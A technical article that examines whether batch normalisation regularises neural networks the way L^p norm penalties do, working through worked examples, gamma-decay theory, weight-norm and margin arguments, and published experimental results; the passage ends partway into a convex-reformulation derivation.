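# Batch normalisation as implicit regularisation, and its comparison with L^p norm penalties

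## Batch normalisation, norm penalties and what equivalence would mean

Batch normalisation (BN) is a step inside a neural network that puts the numbers passing between its layers onto a common scale. A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights and adds up the results. This sum, the unit's activation, passes through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains the network on small random groups of data called batches. After each batch, it moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the network's errors. BN computes the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activation over the batch and uses them to recentre and rescale that activation.

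Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation (BN) in *Batch Normalization* to make training faster. It did, and networks with BN also tended to perform better on unseen data, which faster training does not obviously explain. One proposed explanation is that BN acts like a norm penalty, a much older technique that penalises large values in the network. If so, a plain norm penalty should be able to have the same effect.

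BN is still common in image networks. *SeeDNorm* (2025), which proposes a newer normaliser, attributes this to BN's good fit with convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position of every image, so it makes sense to pool the statistics over positions and images too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends BN for large supervised datasets. For object detection and small batches, its default is group normalisation. For recurrent networks and transformers, it is layer normalisation, which takes its mean and standard deviation over the features of a single example. Large language models have mostly moved to RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use it. None of these replacements mixes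 information between examples, so they cannot share any benefit BN gets from that mixing.

### One unit and four examples

Let μ be the mean and σ² the variance of one unit's activation x over the examples in a batch. BN replaces each x with

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Training adjusts the scale parameter γ and the shift parameter β along with the weights, and each unit has its own pair. The mean and standard deviation in the formula are the batch statistics.

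Suppose the activations in a batch of four are 3, 9, 11 and 17. Their mean is 10 and their deviations from it are −7, −1, 1 and 7. The squared deviations average 25, so the standard deviation is 5, and the normalised activations (ignoring ε) are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. With γ = 2 and β = 1, the unit outputs −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. With γ = 5 and β = 10, it would output the original 3, 9, 11 and 17. Ioffe and Szegedy added γ and β because normalising alone would narrow the range of functions a layer can represent.

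If an example with activation 9 replaces the one with activation 17, the batch becomes 3, 9, 11, 9, with mean 8 and standard deviation 3. The third example's activation is still 11, but its normalised value rises from 0.2 to 1 and its output from 1.4 to 3. Training usually reshuffles the data on every pass, so each example keeps appearing in different batches and its output keeps shifting, an effect called batch noise. Larger batches have less of it because their means and standard deviations vary less from draw to draw. Convolutional layers also pool over positions, so a batch of m images, each with p × q positions, contributes m·p·q values to each mean.

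This noise is unwelcome after training, because a prediction about one image should not depend on which other images are in the batch. At test time, Ioffe and Szegedy therefore replace the batch statistics with population statistics, the mean and standard deviation over the whole data distribution. They estimate these by averaging the batch means and variances over many training batches, and multiply the variance by m/(m − 1) to correct for small samples. A moving average kept during training also works. The two toy batches alone would give an estimated mean of 9 and a variance of 17 × 4/3, or about 22.7. An activation of 11 would then give an output of about 1.84 whatever else was in the batch, because BN with fixed statistics is a fixed linear function of the activation.

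### Norms, penalties and constraints

The L^p norm of a list of numbers is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of their absolute values. For the deviations −7, −1, 1, 7, the L^1 norm is 16 and the L^2 norm, which is ordinary length, is 10. As p grows, the norm approaches the largest absolute value, here 7, which is called the L^∞ norm.

A norm penalty is a term that grows with a norm of some quantity in the network. Training minimises the original loss plus λ times this penalty, where the engineer chooses λ. *Weight Decay*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, shows why this can help, using the example of two thermometers side by side that each read the room temperature with a little error. A model that gives them weights 1 and 1 averages out the errors. A model with weights 501 and −499 has the same total weight and may fit a small training sample slightly better by exploiting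 a chance pattern in the difference between the readings, but it will fail badly on new readings. The squared L^2 norms of the two models are 2 and 500,002, so even a very small λ makes training favour the first. A squared L^2 penalty makes weights small, whereas an L^1 penalty tends to set many of them to exactly zero.

Weight decay means shrinking the weights slightly at each training step. Under plain SGD with learning rate η (the step size), a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on the weight vector w changes the update to

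w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η ∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the unpenalised loss. The factor (1 − ηλ) does the shrinking, so weight decay and the squared L^2 penalty are the same thing in this case. They come apart under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the gradient separately for each weight.

BN imposes a norm constraint, meaning that it requires a norm to take a fixed value. The normalised activations −1.4, −0.2, 0.2, 1.4 have an L^2 norm of 2, and so does every other normalised batch of four, whatever the weights, provided the activations are not all equal and ε is negligible. A penalty, by contrast, lets training accept a larger norm if the loss falls enough as a result. A ceiling on the norm is an intermediate case because, unlike BN's constraint, it allows every smaller value. Weight decay is often described this way, as confining the weights to a ball.

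All of these may reduce the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on unseen data. Anything that reduces this gap is called regularisation. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, found that researchers had used "explicit" and "implicit" regularisation inconsistently, and proposed definitions. An explicit regulariser is a technique whose only purpose is to limit a model's effective capacity, and which can be added or removed without disturbing the rest of the system. Examples are weight decay and dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. Implicit regularisation is the reduction in the gap that comes from features of the architecture, the data or the learning algorithm that serve some other purpose.

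BN counts as implicit regularisation under this distinction, which is based on what a method's designers intended rather than on its mathematical effect. A method designed to speed up training could still act just as an explicit penalty does.

### The 2015 claim and an early measurement

Ioffe and Szegedy proposed BN mainly to reduce what they called internal covariate shift, the change in each layer's inputs as the layers below it learn. In one short paragraph on regularisation, they observed that a network with BN no longer gives a fixed output for a given training example, reported that this helped generalisation in their experiments, and added that dropout could be weakened or removed.

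Their main experiments used Inception, an image classifier, on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. To get the most out of BN, they removed dropout, cut the weight of the L^2 penalty by a factor of five (which improved accuracy on held-out images), distorted the training images less and raised the learning rate. They also shuffled the data more thoroughly, so that the same examples would not repeatedly appear in the same batch. The shuffling improved validation accuracy by about 1%, and they took this as a sign that the randomness in BN had some regularising effect. This is the paper's most direct evidence for that claim, although better shuffling can also help SGD for reasons unrelated to BN.

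The accuracy figures are harder to attribute to regularisation. Plain Inception peaked at 72.2%. Adding only BN raised the peak to 72.7%, and the network matched the original's accuracy in less than half the training steps. The full package of changes reached 73.0% with a learning rate five times the original, and 74.8% with a rate thirty times the original. The largest single gain therefore came from raising the learning rate. The original network could not have trained at that rate, since even the fivefold increase sent its parameters to infinity. Some networks in the paper's best ensemble also still used dropout, at 5% or 10%, compared with 40% in the original Inception.

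A cleaner comparison came from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took a small version of Inception with about 1.6 million parameters, removed every BN layer, and trained both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. These are the test accuracies without data augmentation:

| | With BN | Without BN |
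|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | 85.75% | 82.00% |
| Weight decay | 86.03% | 83.00% |

All four networks classified every training image correctly, so the differences in the table are differences in the generalisation gap. BN narrows this gap from 18.00 to 14.25 points without weight decay and from 17.00 to 13.97 with it. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that BN helps only because the network without it fails to fit the training data. BN may still help by steering the optimiser towards a better solution among the many that fit.

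Zhang and colleagues classed BN as an implicit regulariser and put its effect at "only" 3 to 4%. Random cropping of the training images, a standard form of data augmentation, did about as much for the BN network, raising its test accuracy from 85.75% to 89.31%. They also trained the network with and without BN on CIFAR-10 with randomly assigned labels, which it could fit only by memorising them. Both versions reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so BN did not remove this network's ability to memorise 50,000 arbitrary labels. With weight decay, Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly, but AlexNet, an older image classifier, failed to converge. A theory that equates BN with a norm penalty has to explain an improvement of only a few points.

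### Three places for the penalty

A claim that BN acts as a norm penalty must specify what is penalised, and researchers have proposed three candidates. In *Towards Understanding Regularization in Batch Normalization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2018) derive from batch noise a penalty on the scale parameter γ. It is proportional to γ², and they call it gamma decay. A different account places the penalty on the weights, as weight decay does. In *Deconstructing the Regularization of BatchNorm*, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) place it on the activations, in particular on the feature embedding, which is the vector of activations that enters the final classification layer.

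The toy unit shows how the two differ. Doubling all its weights doubles its four activations, to 6, 18, 22 and 34. Their mean and standard deviation also double, so the normalised values and the output stay the same, even though a squared L^2 penalty on the weights quadruples. Because of this property, called scale invariance, a penalty on the weights in front of a BN layer cannot rule out extravagant functions in the way the thermometer example suggests. Any effect it has must come through the course of training.

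Penalties on γ and on activations are much more closely related. Normalised activations have mean 0 and variance 1, so after scaling by γ and shifting by β, their mean square is always γ² + β² when ε is negligible. For example, the unit's outputs of −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8 have a mean square of 5, and γ² + β² is 4 + 1. Shrinking γ and β therefore shrinks the outputs directly. This relation doesn't hold in a network without BN, where the size of an activation depends on the weights of every layer beneath it.

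Work on BN also uses L^p norms to normalise activations, which is different from penalising a norm. The standard deviation in the BN formula is the L^2 norm of the deviations divided by the square root of the batch size, which is 10/2 = 5 in the toy batch. Other norms can replace it. *Norm matters* (Hoffer, Banner and colleagues, 2018) used the average absolute deviation, which is the L^1 norm divided by the batch size, and multiplied it by √(π/2) so that the two measures agree for bell-shaped data. For the toy batch this gives 4 × 1.253, or 5.01, so the normalised values are almost the same. This version reached the same ImageNet accuracy as ordinary BN. Neither version is a norm penalty by its formula alone, because dividing by a norm adds nothing to the loss and has no λ. The division cancels the norm instead of pushing it towards zero, and the learned parameter γ then sets the scale.

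### What equivalence would predict

If BN improves accuracy by acting as a norm penalty, adding that penalty to a network without BN should recover the improvement. This test can easily be unfair, because removing BN also removes its help with high learning rates and badly scaled initial weights, which a penalty alone may not replace. Dauphin and Cubuk partly addressed this by initialising their BN-free networks with Fixup, which keeps activations from exploding at the start of training.

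The same penalty should also be largely redundant, though not necessarily useless, in a network that already has BN. If BN supplies a penalty somewhat weaker than the best strength, an explicit penalty can make up the difference, but it should help less than it does without BN, and the best λ should be smaller. Ioffe and Szegedy's fivefold cut in the L^2 penalty is consistent with this. So are the figures from Zhang and colleagues, where weight decay raises accuracy by 1.00 percentage point without BN and 0.28 with it, but lowers it by 0.26 when BN is combined with random cropping. These differences are small and come with no measure of how much they vary between runs, so they are a hint at most. Scale invariance also makes them harder to interpret, since weight decay in a BN network may be acting on the step size rather than on capacity.

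If the two methods are equivalent, they should also produce similar networks, not just similar scores. The networks should have activations of similar size, depend on individual units to a similar degree, and handle blurred or noisy images about equally well. This prediction is the hardest to satisfy by accident. Similar accuracy gains are weaker evidence of equivalence, because many unrelated techniques raise test accuracy by three or four points, as random cropping did on CIFAR-10.

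## The view that batch noise penalises the scale parameters

Of the three proposed penalties, the one on the scale parameter γ has the most direct link to how BN works. Luo and colleagues averaged the training loss over batch noise and found that it roughly equals the loss of a noise-free network plus this penalty, called gamma decay. The noise-free network uses population normalisation (PN), which replaces BN's batch statistics with population statistics during training.

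Noise can act as a penalty because most losses curve upwards. Suppose the correct output is 0, a unit outputs 2, and the loss is the squared error, 4. If noise moves the output to 1.5 half the time and to 2.5 the other half, the average loss is (2.25 + 6.25)/2 = 4.25. The extra 0.25 is the variance of the noise. BN multiplies the normalised activation by γ, noise included, so doubling γ doubles the noise and quadruples the extra loss. Keeping γ small can therefore reduce that loss. This kind of reasoning predates BN. Christopher Bishop argued in 1995 that training on noisy inputs is equivalent to Tikhonov regularisation, a family of squared penalties that includes weight decay.

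### How large the noise is

Luo and colleagues took their model of the noise from *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks* (Teye, Azizpour and Smith, 2018). Teye and colleagues ran a trained BN network many times on the same input with different accompanying batches, and used the spread of the outputs to estimate how uncertain the prediction was.

Let M be the batch size, μ_P and σ_P the population mean and standard deviation of a unit's activation, and μ_B and σ_B the batch versions. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws is approximately Gaussian (bell-shaped). The model is therefore

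μ_B ~ N(μ_P, σ_P²/M)

σ_B ~ N(σ_P, (ρ + 2)/(4M)), when σ_P = 1

where N(a, b) is a Gaussian distribution with mean a and variance b. The number ρ is the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of the activation's distribution are compared with a Gaussian, for which ρ = 0. The second formula takes three steps. When σ_P = 1, a squared deviation from the mean has variance ρ + 2. Averaging M of them divides this by M. Taking the square root halves small departures from 1, which divides the variance by another 4.

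The table below gives the typical errors (one standard deviation) for a Gaussian activation with unit variance. The last column gives the strength of gamma decay, ζ, in a simple linear case explained after the table.

| Batch size M | Error in the batch mean | Error in the batch standard deviation | ζ = 1/(2M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.177 | 0.125 | 0.0156 |
| 128 | 0.088 | 0.063 | 0.0039 |
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |

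Increasing the batch size from 32 to 1,024 examples divides the standard deviation of the noise by about 5.7 and the penalty by 32, because the penalty is proportional to the noise variance.

Direct evidence for the Gaussian shape is limited. Teye and colleagues recorded batch means and standard deviations for one unit in each of two hidden layers while training on a yacht hydrodynamics dataset of 308 examples. The values followed the predicted curves closely at several batch sizes and stages of training. Shekhovtsov and Flach also modelled the batch statistics as random in *Stochastic Normalizations as Bayesian Learning* (2018), and pointed out that the randomness is in the parameters, not in the activations. All the examples in a batch share the same μ_B and σ_B, so the effect is the same as randomly perturbing the unit's scale and shift once per batch.

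In convolutional layers, the batch size in the theory is not simply the number of images, because batch normalisation also pools over positions within each image, and those positions are not independent draws. Kosson, Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Ghost Noise for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, split each channel's variance (a channel is the output of one filter) into a part between images, V_b, and a part within images, V_w, with V_b + V_w = 1. For a batch of M images with I positions each, the variance of the batch mean is then (V_b + V_w/I)/M. If a channel has 64 positions and 90% of its variance is within images, its batch mean at M = 32 has the same variance as that of an ordinary unit with a batch of about 280. Kosson and colleagues measured the noise from groups of 32 images in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and compared it with the formula for an ordinary unit at a batch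 size of 256. The shapes of the distributions were similar on average but varied considerably between layers and channels.

Kosson and colleagues also tested whether this matters for accuracy. They normalised with the full batch, then added noise by either computing the shift and scale from a small random sample of real activations or drawing them independently for each channel from the theoretical distributions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the theoretical noise improved accuracy somewhat, about as much as dropout but less than the sampled noise. They suggest that the sampled noise works better because its size differs from channel to channel. Another possible reason is that one random sample sets the noise for every channel in the layer, so channels that respond to the same images get correlated noise. In either case, the simple Gaussian model leaves out something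 that affects accuracy.

### From noise to a penalty on γ²

The derivation concerns a single unit. Let x be its activation before normalisation and z = (x − μ_P)/σ_P the same activation normalised with population statistics. PN outputs u = γz + β, and BN outputs a noisy version of this, û. Luo and colleagues write the loss on an example with label t as

ℓ(u) = A(u) − t·u

where A is an upward-curving function that depends on the type of unit. Its slope A′(u) is the unit's prediction. For a linear unit trained on half the squared error, A(u) = u²/2, so the prediction is u itself and the curvature A″(u) is 1 everywhere.

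The next step is a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near u by a parabola:

ℓ(û) ≈ ℓ(u) + (A′(u) − t)(û − u) + ½ A″(u)(û − u)²

Set σ_P = 1, and let a be the error in the batch mean and b the error in the batch standard deviation. Then û − u is approximately −γ(a + bz). Its average square is γ² times 1/M + z²(ρ + 2)/(4M), provided a and b are uncorrelated and terms of order 1/M² are negligible. Luo and colleagues argue that the middle term of the expansion averages out to almost nothing. Averaging the rest over the training examples gives

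average BN loss ≈ PN loss + ζγ²

ζ = (1/2M) · mean[A″(u)] + ((ρ + 2)/8M) · mean[A″(u) z²]

The 1/2M term in ζ comes from noise in the batch mean, which shifts every output in the batch by the same amount. This term is therefore proportional to the average curvature of the loss. For a ReLU unit, which outputs max(0, u), Luo and colleagues use a smooth approximation whose curvature is the sigmoid function. The sigmoid is close to 1 where the unit is strongly active and close to 0 where it is inactive, so decay is stronger for units with large outputs. They interpret this as encouraging units to have similar magnitudes and discouraging the network from relying on any one unit.

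The part with ρ + 2 comes from noise in the batch standard deviation. This noise rescales the outputs, so it moves extreme activations the most, which is why the factor z² appears. The average of A″(u)z² estimates the Fisher information of γ, which measures how sharply the loss responds to a change in γ. Luo and colleagues interpret this part as a penalty on large gradients and, with several units, on correlations between them. The penalty is stronger for activations with heavy tails.

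In the linear case with Gaussian activations, the two parts are 1/(2M) and 1/(4M), so ζ = 3/(4M), or 0.023 at M = 32. For a ReLU unit with β = 0 and activations symmetric around zero, the sigmoid averages one half, and ζ drops to 3/(8M).

ζ depends on the batch size, the data and the current state of the network, so engineers don't set it directly, and it can change a great deal during training. For example, the curvature in a logistic classifier is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so an example's contribution to the penalty nearly disappears as p approaches 0 or 1.

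Averaging over the noise also leaves out part of its effect. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) applies a similar expansion to noise added at every hidden layer, and averages over the noise to isolate the effect that keeps the same sign from batch to batch. In training, each step uses one random draw, which may push the parameters in any direction. PN with gamma decay has no counterpart to this random effect, so even a perfect formula for ζ would not reproduce BN training step by step.

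### A test with a teacher and a student

Luo and colleagues tested the formula on a problem simple enough to solve almost exactly. A fixed "teacher" produces each label by taking a weighted sum of 4,096 Gaussian inputs and adding noise with variance 0.25. A "student" with the same number of weights is trained to learn the weighted sum from P examples. The important quantity is the load α = P/4,096. Error is scaled so that a student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

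A linear student trained with plain SGD, without normalisation, overfits badly when α is close to 1, because it then has just enough weights to fit the noise in the labels exactly. For α below 1 its error is 1 − α + 0.25α/(1 − α), which is 0.75 at α = 0.5 and goes to infinity at α = 1. At α = 0.9 the error is 2.35, far worse than always predicting zero. With more data the error falls again, to 0.25 at α = 2.

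BN was compared with weight normalisation (WN) plus gamma decay. WN divides a weight vector by its length and learns the length separately, without using batch statistics. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, as here, the standard deviation of the activation is proportional to the length of the weight vector, so WN and PN are the same apart from a constant. Adding gamma decay to a linear student with WN turns the problem into ridge regression, which is linear regression with a squared L^2 penalty, and its error has an exact formula.

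The student in this test has no shift parameter and does not subtract the batch mean, so ζ includes only the standard-deviation term, 1/(4M). Luo and colleagues did not halve the squared error in their loss, so ζ doubles to 1/(2M). They trained the BN student with M = 32 at a range of loads, and its errors fell on the theoretical curve for WN with ζ = 1/64.

The result confirms the algebra in a setting that satisfies its assumptions by construction: one layer, Gaussian inputs and a loss with constant curvature. It also shows that the penalty is weak. The best ζ for this problem is 0.25, the variance of the label noise, while BN at M = 32 gives 1/64, a sixteenth of that. At α = 1 the ridge formula gives an error of about 0.94 for ζ = 1/64 and 0.39 for ζ = 0.25. BN could reach 0.25 only with batches of two, where the Gaussian approximation breaks down. An engineer can match the λ of an ordinary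 penalty to the noise in the data, but BN's penalty depends on the batch size, which people usually choose for speed and memory.

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with a ReLU student and a batch size of 16 according to the text, or 32 according to the plot's caption. The predicted strength for ReLU is ζ = 1/(4M). No exact solution exists for this student with gamma decay, so they compared simulations of BN with simulations of WN plus the predicted penalty, and the results again matched closely. This is a somewhat harder test because the curvature is no longer constant, although the network still has only one layer.

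### Does γ grow when the noise shrinks?

For deeper networks, the theory predicts that larger batches mean less noise, weaker decay and therefore larger γ. Luo and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with BN in just one layer, varying the layer and the batch size. In each case, both γ² and the validation loss increased with batch size.

The result is in the predicted direction, but other explanations are possible. Luo and colleagues raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, so the networks differed in more than noise. γ² and the validation loss also rose together, which does not establish that the larger γ caused the worse loss. The expected effect may also be small. In their analysis of a ReLU student learning from a noise-free teacher, γ settles at 1/(1 + 2ζ) instead of 1. With ζ = 1/64, γ is 0.97, a reduction of 3%.

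They also took a network trained with BN until its parameters had nearly stopped changing, folded the normalisation into the weights, and continued training with plain SGD at a low learning rate. The training loss fell, the validation loss rose, and the weights grew in every layer they plotted. Luo and colleagues attribute the growth to the loss of regularisation. But removing BN this way removes both the normalisation and the noise. Continuing with PN instead would have separated their effects. Weights also tend to keep growing in any unpenalised classifier that already fits its training data, since larger outputs make correct predictions more confident and lower the loss further.

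### Where the derivation may fail

The middle term of the Taylor expansion is a weak point. After averaging over the noise, it equals

((ρ + 2)/4M) · γ · mean[(A′(u) − t) z]

Luo and colleagues drop this term because it is zero on average if the network's prediction for each input matches the mean label for that input. A network early in training does not meet this condition, and a small network may never meet it.

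The term arises because dividing by a noisy number makes the result too large on average. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and the batch estimate is off by 0.125, the typical error at M = 32. If 0.875 and 1.125 are equally likely, the average of 1/0.875 and 1/1.125 is 1.016. BN's outputs are then about 1.6% further from β on average than PN's, and training can compensate by making γ slightly smaller. A lower γ in small batches could therefore be partly a correction for this bias, which is unrelated to regularisation. In the linear case, the correction is about as large as the shrinkage from gamma decay.

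The derivation also assumes that the units in a layer are independent, but units often respond to the same features, and their batch statistics are computed from the same examples. If two units have unit variance and a correlation of 0.9, the errors in their batch means at M = 32 have a covariance of 0.9/32, or 0.028, nearly as large as each error's own variance of 0.031. The sum of ζγ² over units omits the terms that this covariance adds to the expansion, which are proportional to the product of the two units' scale parameters and may be positive or negative.

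The most serious problem for deep networks is that the penalty can be negative. In the one-layer case the curvature A″ is never negative, so noise always raises the average loss. In a deep network, the corresponding quantity comes from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Later layers can make the loss curve downwards in some directions, which makes the Hessian's diagonal entries negative for some units. For those units ζ can also be negative, and the noise then favours a larger γ. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that the Hessian is approximately free of negative curvature near the end of training, when the network approaches a minimum of the loss. If so, gamma decay describes the end of training better than the earlier stages, when a regulariser can have much of its effect.

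### What a later normalisation layer does

A further difficulty arises when a BN layer's outputs pass through a ReLU and a set of weights into another BN layer. Multiplying every γ and β in the first layer by the same positive number c also multiplies the second layer's inputs by c, because the ReLU and the weights preserve the factor. The second layer's normalisation cancels this factor, just as it cancels a change in the scale of the weights, so the network computes the same function as before if ε is negligible.

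Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Guidelines for the Regularization of Gammas in Batch Normalization*, derive this result with β set to zero. They also show that the gradient with respect to γ shrinks in proportion to 1/‖γ‖, where ‖γ‖ is the length of the vector of all the layer's scale parameters. When they varied the initial γ in a ResNet-18, the first training step changed the direction of that vector by an amount close to the predicted 1/‖γ‖².

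They do not apply this to batch noise, but it has a direct consequence for gamma decay. If the loss doesn't change when all the outputs of a layer grow by a factor of c, then its curvature with respect to those outputs must fall by a factor of c². Since ζ is proportional to the curvature, doubling every γ and β quadruples γ² and divides ζ by four, so the product ζγ² does not change. The noise term can still favour one unit over another, or β over γ, but it does not affect the overall scale of the layer's parameters, which a norm penalty would reduce.

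This limits what the one-layer-at-a-time experiment can show. With BN in only one layer, no later BN layer cancels the scale, so the noise can influence γ². But most networks that use BN have it in nearly every layer.

The argument changes for a residual network (ResNet), where a skip connection carries each block's input around the block and adds it to the block's result. Doubling the γ of the last BN layer in a block doubles the block's result but not the input added to it. The sum therefore changes by more than a constant factor, and later normalisation cannot undo the change. This means the noise term can affect the scale of γ in these layers, and also in any BN layer with no normalisation between it and the network's output.

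### Explicit decay on γ and β

Luo and colleagues report in an appendix, without giving figures, that a constant decay factor for γ hardly improved generalisation in large-batch training, and they turned to dropout instead. If gamma decay were an ordinary penalty, this fixed squared L^2 penalty should have been able to replace it when large batches made the noise too weak. In their ResNet-18 experiments, however, PN with the data-dependent ζ kept up with BN.

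The rescaling argument offers one explanation for the difference. When another BN layer follows, a constant penalty keeps shrinking the common scale of γ, but the noise term doesn't affect that scale. The shrinking doesn't change the function the network computes, but it increases the effective learning rate of γ (the step size for the direction of the γ vector), which Kim and colleagues find to be the ordinary learning rate divided by ‖γ‖². A constant penalty on γ therefore works partly by changing the step size.

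Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization*, tested weight decay on γ and β in networks that already used BN. On CIFAR-100 it raised validation accuracy by a small but statistically significant 0.3 percentage points over ten runs (P = 0.002). On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy rose by 0.91 points in a ResNet-50 but fell by 0.13 in Inception-v3, which has no skip connections. On SVHN, a set of house-number images where the baseline already reached 98.79%, accuracy did not change.

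To explain the Caltech-256 results, Summers and Dinneen argue that decay on γ and β can regularise only if some path leads from the BN layer to the output without passing through another normalisation layer, which would undo the shrinking. ResNets have many such paths, while Inception-v3 has them only in its last block. The explanation fits the rescaling argument, but the comparison involves only two architectures, and the Inception-v3 result is a very small difference averaged over three runs.

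Another of their results casts some doubt on the idea that the benefit comes from small γ. On CIFAR-100 they compared pulling γ towards 0, as gamma decay does, with pulling it towards 1, and found no significant difference (P = 0.46). If small γ were the reason for the benefit, pulling it towards 1 should have worked less well, though ten runs may be too few to detect a small difference. The decay also applied to β, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from γ.

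Kim and colleagues grouped the scale parameters γ by their position in residual networks. Their baseline applied an L^2 penalty to the weights only, then they added the same penalty to one group at a time. They used the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset of cats and dogs, and averaged three runs for each result. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, for three of the networks.

| γ with added penalty | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 |
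|---|---|---|---|
| Last BN layer in each block | +1.84 | +2.41 | +4.75 |
| Skip path where the image shrinks | −0.99 | −3.07 | −1.78 |
| First BN layer of the network | −0.69 | −0.63 | +1.38 |
| All other BN layers | +1.03 | +1.11 | +1.92 |

Kim and colleagues use the balance between each block and its skip connection to explain why the same penalty helps in one place and hurts in another. They assume that residual networks train better when the skip connection dominates, so that each block makes only a small change to its input. In their account, shrinking the last γ in a block helps because it weakens the block. Where the network reduces the image's resolution, the skip path has its own BN layer, and shrinking that layer's γ hurts because it weakens the skip path. For the remaining layers, where later normalisation removes the scale, they attribute the gain to a higher effective learning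 rate.

The figures have no error bars, and the table lists identical results for ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2, so at least one row is probably a copying error. Still, in every network listed for this dataset, the skip-path penalty lowered accuracy and the penalty on the last BN layer of each block raised it. We would not expect this pattern if small γ were good in itself. The experiments rule out a uniform penalty on γ as a substitute for gamma decay, but they do not refute gamma decay itself, because ζ can also differ between layers.

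Many BN networks are already trained with such a uniform penalty. Kim and colleagues note that PyTorch applies weight decay to all trainable parameters by default, including γ and β. Users of TensorFlow and Keras usually apply it only to the weights. Two published BN networks with the same reported weight decay may therefore differ in whether weight decay, as well as batch noise, is shrinking γ.

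## The view that batch normalisation controls the size of the weights

Gamma decay acts on a single number per unit, whereas norm penalties more often act on the weights. Another explanation of BN's benefit is that it controls the size of the weights. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea furthest, treating BN as a norm constraint. The aim of training is then to find the classifier with the largest margin while the norm of each layer's weights stays fixed.

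### Margins under a fixed norm

Suppose a network sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1, by the sign of its output. The product of the output and the label is positive when an example is classified correctly, and the margin is the smallest such product over the training set. A large margin suggests that no training example is close to being misclassified, but large weights can also inflate it. In a ReLU network without constant terms, doubling the weights of one layer doubles every output, and therefore the margin, without changing any classification.

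Banburski and colleagues therefore split the weights W_k of layer k into a size and a direction:

W_k = ρ_k V_k

Here ρ_k is the L^p norm of W_k, and V_k has norm 1. The network's output is ρ times the output of the normalised network, where ρ is the product of all the layers' norms. A standard bound on the error rate for unseen data contains the ratio of complexity to margin, where complexity measures how well networks of this kind can fit random labels. Both quantities are proportional to ρ, so ρ cancels, and the bound is lowest when the normalised network has the largest margin. Minimising the norm of the weights while requiring a margin of at least 1 gives the same solution, which connects the unit-norm constraint on V_k with norm penalties.

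Training does not maximise the margin explicitly, but minimising some common losses has this effect once ρ is large. The exponential loss sums e^(−ρm) over the training examples, where m is an example's label times the normalised output. Suppose one choice of normalised weights gives two examples m values of 1 and 3, and another gives both of them 1.5. At ρ = 1 the losses are 0.418 and 0.446, so the first choice is better. At ρ = 10 the second choice has a loss about 74 times smaller, because the example with the smallest m now dominates the sum.

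To keep the L^2 norm of a weight vector fixed, a method has to remove the part of each gradient step that points along the vector, since that part changes its length. Banburski and colleagues show that WN does this. They find the same projection in BN's gradient when they leave out the batch mean, γ and β and treat the inputs as fixed. They do not link normalisation to a fixed L^p norm for other values of p. They also note that BN controls the norms of the activations directly, but those of the weight matrices only indirectly, so it implements "a somewhat weaker version of the generalization bound".

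Another of their results makes it harder to credit BN with the benefit. Let v be the direction of a weight vector w of length ρ, let g be the downhill gradient with respect to w, and let S be the operation that removes the part of g along v. The direction then changes at these rates:

with WN: ρ · S g

with ordinary gradient descent: (1/ρ) · S g

The rates differ by a factor of ρ², but both are zero exactly when S g = 0, so ordinary gradient descent has the same critical points. Banburski and colleagues conclude that it too leads to maximum-margin solutions under an L^2 constraint.

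This could help to explain why networks generalise with or without BN, but not why the small Inception network did 3.75 percentage points better on CIFAR-10 with BN. Two methods with the same critical points may still end at different ones, and Banburski and colleagues acknowledge that networks without normalisation generalise less well in practice. If so, BN's advantage comes from the path that training takes, not from the constraint. Their analysis also assumes infinitely small steps and training data that the network classifies perfectly. For linear models with BN, later theory suggests that training equalises the margins on all examples instead of maximising the smallest one.

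### A convex problem with an L^1 penalty

Ergen, Sahiner and colleagues (2021), in *Demystifying Batch Normalization in ReLU Networks*, derive an actual norm penalty. They show that the training problem for networks with both BN and weight decay has the same optimal value as a convex problem, in which every local minimum is a global minimum.

The three-step derivation uses a network with one hidden layer and one output. Each hidden unit has a vector of incoming weights w, the batch normalisation parameters γ and β, and an output weight v. The loss is half the squared error plus λ/2 times the sum of the squares of all these parameters.

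First, the penalty on w drops out. BN cancels the length of w, so training can shrink w towards zero without changing the function.

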